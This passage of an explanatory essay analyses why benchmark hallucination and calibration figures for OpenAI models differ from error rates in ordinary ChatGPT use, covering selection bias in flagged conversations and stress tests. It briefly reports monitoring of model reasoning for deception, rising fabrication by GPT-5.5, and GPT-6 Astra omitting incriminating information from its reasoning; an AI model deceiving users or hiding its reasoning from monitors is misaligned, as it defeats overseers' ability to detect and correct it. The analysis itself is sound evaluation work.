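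The grader's reliability is hard to judge. People who checked claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. But this figure can't describe a random sample of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If the grader rejects 4.5% of claims and people reject fewer, the two can disagree on at most 9%, not 25%. The checked claims probably included more doubtful ones, or came from models that make more mistakes. Small grading faults also matter when error rates are this low, since a grader that wrongly rejected 2% of true claims would produce more than two fifths of gpt-5-thinking's measured errors.

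A later test counted responses with any error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports errors in 6.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses with web search and 12.0% without, on ChatGPT queries from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. The rates for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 8.8% and 12.7%. OpenAI advertised a 30% reduction in responses with errors, but without search the reduction was only about 6%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) breaks down the results by topic and reports that, with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events.

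These rates are from 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. The hallucination sections of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results only on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, so they give no error rate for representative conversations.

### Why the same model errs more often on SimpleQA

gpt-5-thinking's error rate on SimpleQA is about nine times its rate per claim in conversations. The error filter explains some of this ratio, but the two tests differ in several other ways.

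Web access is the most obvious difference. Search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's ChatGPT responses that contained an error. But it can't explain most of the gap, because gpt-5-thinking also makes few errors without search on questions that weren't selected for causing errors. OpenAI tested this with LongFact, a set of machine-written questions that ask for detailed accounts of things and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that about 1% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on LongFact and just under 4% on FActScore.

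A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include. If it is unlikely to get the date of a minor award right, it can leave the award out, and the reader may never notice. A SimpleQA question, by contrast, is about a single fact, such as that date. A long response also contains many easy claims, such as a famous person's nationality, which lower the error rate per claim without making the hard claims more reliable.

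The term "hallucination rate" also causes confusion because benchmarks calculate it with different denominators. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly, got 40% wrong and declined the rest. OpenAI divides the wrong answers by all questions, which gives a rate of 40%. Another benchmark, described in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, divides them only by the questions the model got wrong or declined. GPT-5.5's rate of 85.53% on that benchmark is therefore not the share of all questions it gets wrong. By the same method, gpt-5-thinking's rate on SimpleQA would be 89%.

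SimpleQA is also a poor guide to how much a new model has improved in conversation. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell only from 46% to 40%, while wrong claims in ChatGPT fell by about two thirds. Better searching explains only part of that drop, since OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on LongFact and FActScore without web access. Models can also rank differently in conversation than on SimpleQA. The o3 model did about as well as gpt-5-main on SimpleQA, but in conversations it was almost twice as likely to make a major error.

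The gap is similar for Humanity's Last Exam, though its questions have even less in common with ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 34.5% on the exam without tools, while 88% of its ChatGPT responses without search had no detected error. With search and a Python tool, its exam score rose to 45.5%.

### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

Since 2026, OpenAI has mainly reported factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. *Introducing GPT-5.4* and the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all use such conversations. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports the company's results for a faster model on flagged conversations and on separate high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance.

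| Models compared | Prompts | Change in claims | Change in responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | flagged | 33% less likely to be false | 18% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | flagged | 23% more likely to be correct | 3% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | flagged | 37.3% fewer inaccurate | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant | high-stakes | 52.5% fewer false | not given |

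OpenAI described GPT-5.5's claims as 23% more likely to be correct, which differs from its wording for GPT-5.4. An increase of that size is possible only if the older model's claims were right at most 81% of the time. That could be true on a set of hard conversations, but OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false. Responses improved much less than individual claims because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so each response has more chances to include a false one.

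Flagged conversations come from real use, but they are also selected on errors, with the user in the role of the filter. This puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose an old model and a new one each make an error in 10% of conversations, and users flag all the old model's errors. OpenAI then runs both models on the flagged conversations. If *e* is a model's ordinary error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between its errors and those that users flagged, its error rate on the flagged set is

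$$e+\rho\,(1-e)$$

If the old model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 between two runs, its error rate on the set is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. If the new model's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the old model's, its error rate on the set is 37%. The new model appears to make a third fewer errors, although both models have the same 10% error rate in ordinary use.

The correlations in this example are invented, and the improvements OpenAI reports may be mostly genuine. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, expects such a test to give any new model only a small edge. Its size depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI says only that they were "prior models". If those models were older than both of the models being compared, neither is tested on its own mistakes, though the older of the two may still be more similar to the models that made them.

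For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a second measure, the share of conversations in which a model repeats the specific error the user flagged. It helps check whether known mistakes have disappeared, but it could be even more biased as a comparison between models, because a model that made some of the flagged errors is especially likely to make them again. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in the Astra card for a test of harmful requests. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on that test because attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

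Flagging also depends on what users notice. Someone who knows a local shop's opening hours will spot a wrong answer about them, but few people will spot an invented detail about an unfamiliar court case. Flagged conversations therefore probably contain too few of the plausible errors that mislead people most easily. They may also contain right answers that users wrongly disputed.

The results for GPT-5.5 illustrate why representative conversations are still necessary. GPT-5.5's claims were more accurate than GPT-5.4's on flagged conversations. But when OpenAI looked for deceptive behaviour on representative prompts, the results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, and says it will investigate further.

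The method behind this second result also has weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company takes conversations representative of the previous model's traffic, has the new model replace the final response in each, and labels the new responses automatically. The earlier turns still come from the old model, and people's questions change over time. When OpenAI used the method on GPT-5.4, the rates differed from those in the model's actual traffic. So neither test settles whether GPT-5.5 is more factual in ordinary use. A fairer comparison would use random samples of each model's own traffic and the same grader for both.

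### Confidence on questions people really ask

OpenAI's published results on factual accuracy in ChatGPT conversations don't include the models' confidence in their claims, so they can't show whether the models were calibrated. But a model's average overconfidence can't exceed the share of its claims that are wrong, which was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.9% for GPT-4o, provided the grader is roughly right. GPT-4o's average overconfidence in ordinary conversations must therefore be far below the 45 points of calibration error that Chhikara measured on SimpleQA.

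The remaining errors can still be harmful when the average is low. The model might have assigned complete confidence to all of the 4.5% of claims that were wrong, in which case its confidence would have given users no warning of them. Underconfidence can also be much larger than overconfidence when most claims are right. With the same error rate, a model that gave 70% confidence to every claim would be underconfident by 25.5 points.

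One of OpenAI's measurements on live traffic involves confidence. OpenAI used monitoring models to check the written reasoning behind a large sample of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses for deception, a category that includes "being overconfident in the final answer compared to internal reasoning". OpenAI reports that 1.6% of responses were deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. It doesn't say how many of these cases involved overconfidence.

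The monitor compares the answer with the model's reasoning and not with the truth, so even a separate figure for overconfidence would not measure calibration. An answer that confidently states a falsehood would pass if the reasoning were equally confident of it. Such monitoring may also become less reliable. In adversarial tests and other investigations, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

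Some studies have measured models' stated confidence on questions that people asked for their own reasons, mostly in search engines. The results vary widely, even for the same model. Chhikara found GPT-4o badly calibrated on FaVIQ, while Xu and colleagues found that its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy on Natural Questions. The two studies used different prompts and reported different measures, so their results are only roughly comparable.

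Search queries are an imperfect substitute for chatbot conversations. Both datasets consist of short questions whose answers annotators could find and write down. People also ask chatbots to draft a letter, explain a diagnosis or continue an argument from earlier in the conversation, and these requests may not have a single right answer.

The same variety makes it hard to measure calibration in typical use from logs. Users rarely ask for a probability, and the conversation seldom shows whether the answer was true. A long response may combine a claim that is certain with one that is doubtful, and words such as "probably" don't correspond to fixed percentages. Researchers can ask the model for a number afterwards, but the user never saw that number, and it can depend on how they ask.

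A developer could still run a useful study by drawing claims at random from logged responses, asking the model for its confidence in each one, and having experts check the claims without seeing the confidence. At an error rate of 4.5%, a sample of 2,000 claims would contain about 90 errors, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of average overconfidence but not for a detailed plot of accuracy at every confidence level. The developer would also need to report separate results for subjects such as medicine, because an overall average could hide differences between them.

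### The case for stress tests

Filtered benchmarks are useful because errors are rare in ordinary conversations. To find 100 wrong claims by gpt-5-thinking, a researcher would have to check about 2,200 claims drawn at random from such conversations, but only 250 questions on SimpleQA. Collecting errors on purpose therefore saves a lot of work for researchers who want to study what confident errors look like or test whether a new training method reduces them.

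A benchmark can also show that a type of failure exists. If the answer key is right, even a single wrong answer given with 99% confidence is a confident error, however the question was chosen. A benchmark can also be used to compare two models if neither is more similar than the other to the models used to filter the questions. For example, Humanity's Last Exam allows a fairly even comparison between models from xAI and DeepSeek, because neither company's models were used in the filtering.

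Rare errors can matter more than high average accuracy. A patient asking about an unusual combination of drugs gains little from knowing that ChatGPT is usually right about recipes. An error rate below 1% on legal questions could still allow thousands of errors in a million claims, and some could lose people money or a court case. Specialists also ask harder questions than most users, so their experience may be closer to Humanity's Last Exam than to the average conversation. For these purposes, a demanding test is better than a representative one, but it has to cover the right subject, since obscure questions about awards and albums reveal little about drug safety.

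Treating the result of a stress test as a description of ordinary performance is a mistake. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman argued that researchers often make language systems sound less capable than they are, for instance by citing the failures of outdated models, or failures on deliberately difficult tests, as if they applied to current systems in general. Such claims can leave people less prepared for the harm that more capable systems could do. Someone who concluded from SimpleQA that GPT-4o is wrong about half the time in ordinary use would make this mistake, and might underestimate how readily people will come to rely on it.

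Bowman's warning is compatible with the case for stress tests. People who rely on a model because it is usually right are less likely to check its answers, so high everyday accuracy can make rare confident errors more dangerous.

Lin and colleagues, who introduced TruthfulQA, describe its questions as a test of a weakness rather than of how well models do a useful task. They caution that the results may over- or underestimate how truthful a deployed system is, because the questions did not come from one. An underestimate is likely if popular misconceptions come up less often in real conversations. An overestimate is also possible, because the benchmark counts "no comment" as truthful and doesn't test long conversations. Lin and colleagues suspect that showing a model examples from the benchmark before testing it would also make it look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

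### Why no fixed correction works

Dividing a benchmark's error rate by some factor would be a convenient way to estimate the rate in typical use, but the factor may not hold for newer models. OpenAI uses this method in a test of gender stereotypes, which has more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o-mini had often given biased responses. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by 10. The prompts were chosen for GPT-4o-mini's failures, and newer models may fail on different ones. OpenAI still divides by 10 in the GPT-5.4 card, but it now says only that it expects less bias in typical use and no longer says it would be ten times less.

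Other results from OpenAI imply very different factors. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 5.4% of responses to prompts like those that had previously led to deception, compared with 1.6% in live traffic, a ratio of about 3.4. The ratio for GPT-5.1 Thinking was only 1.5. In a harassment test built around earlier models' failures, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056% for representative conversations, which is about 300 times lower. Much of that difference arises because few ordinary conversations involve harassment, but the subjects of SimpleQA's questions are also rare in ordinary use.

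These tests concern behaviour other than factual accuracy, so their ratios can't be used to correct results from SimpleQA or Humanity's Last Exam. But they show that the ratio depends on the model, the kind of failure and how often the relevant situation comes up, so no single factor can convert one rate into the other.

Using a benchmark's calibration error to correct a model's stated confidence would be just as unreliable. Suppose GPT-4o states 95% confidence in a claim in an ordinary conversation. A user who has read that its calibration error on SimpleQA is 45 points might subtract that and put the claim at 50%. If claims at that stated confidence are as accurate as GPT-4o's claims in ChatGPT generally, about 87% of them are right. The stated 95% would then be 8 points too high, and the corrected 50% would be 37 points too low.
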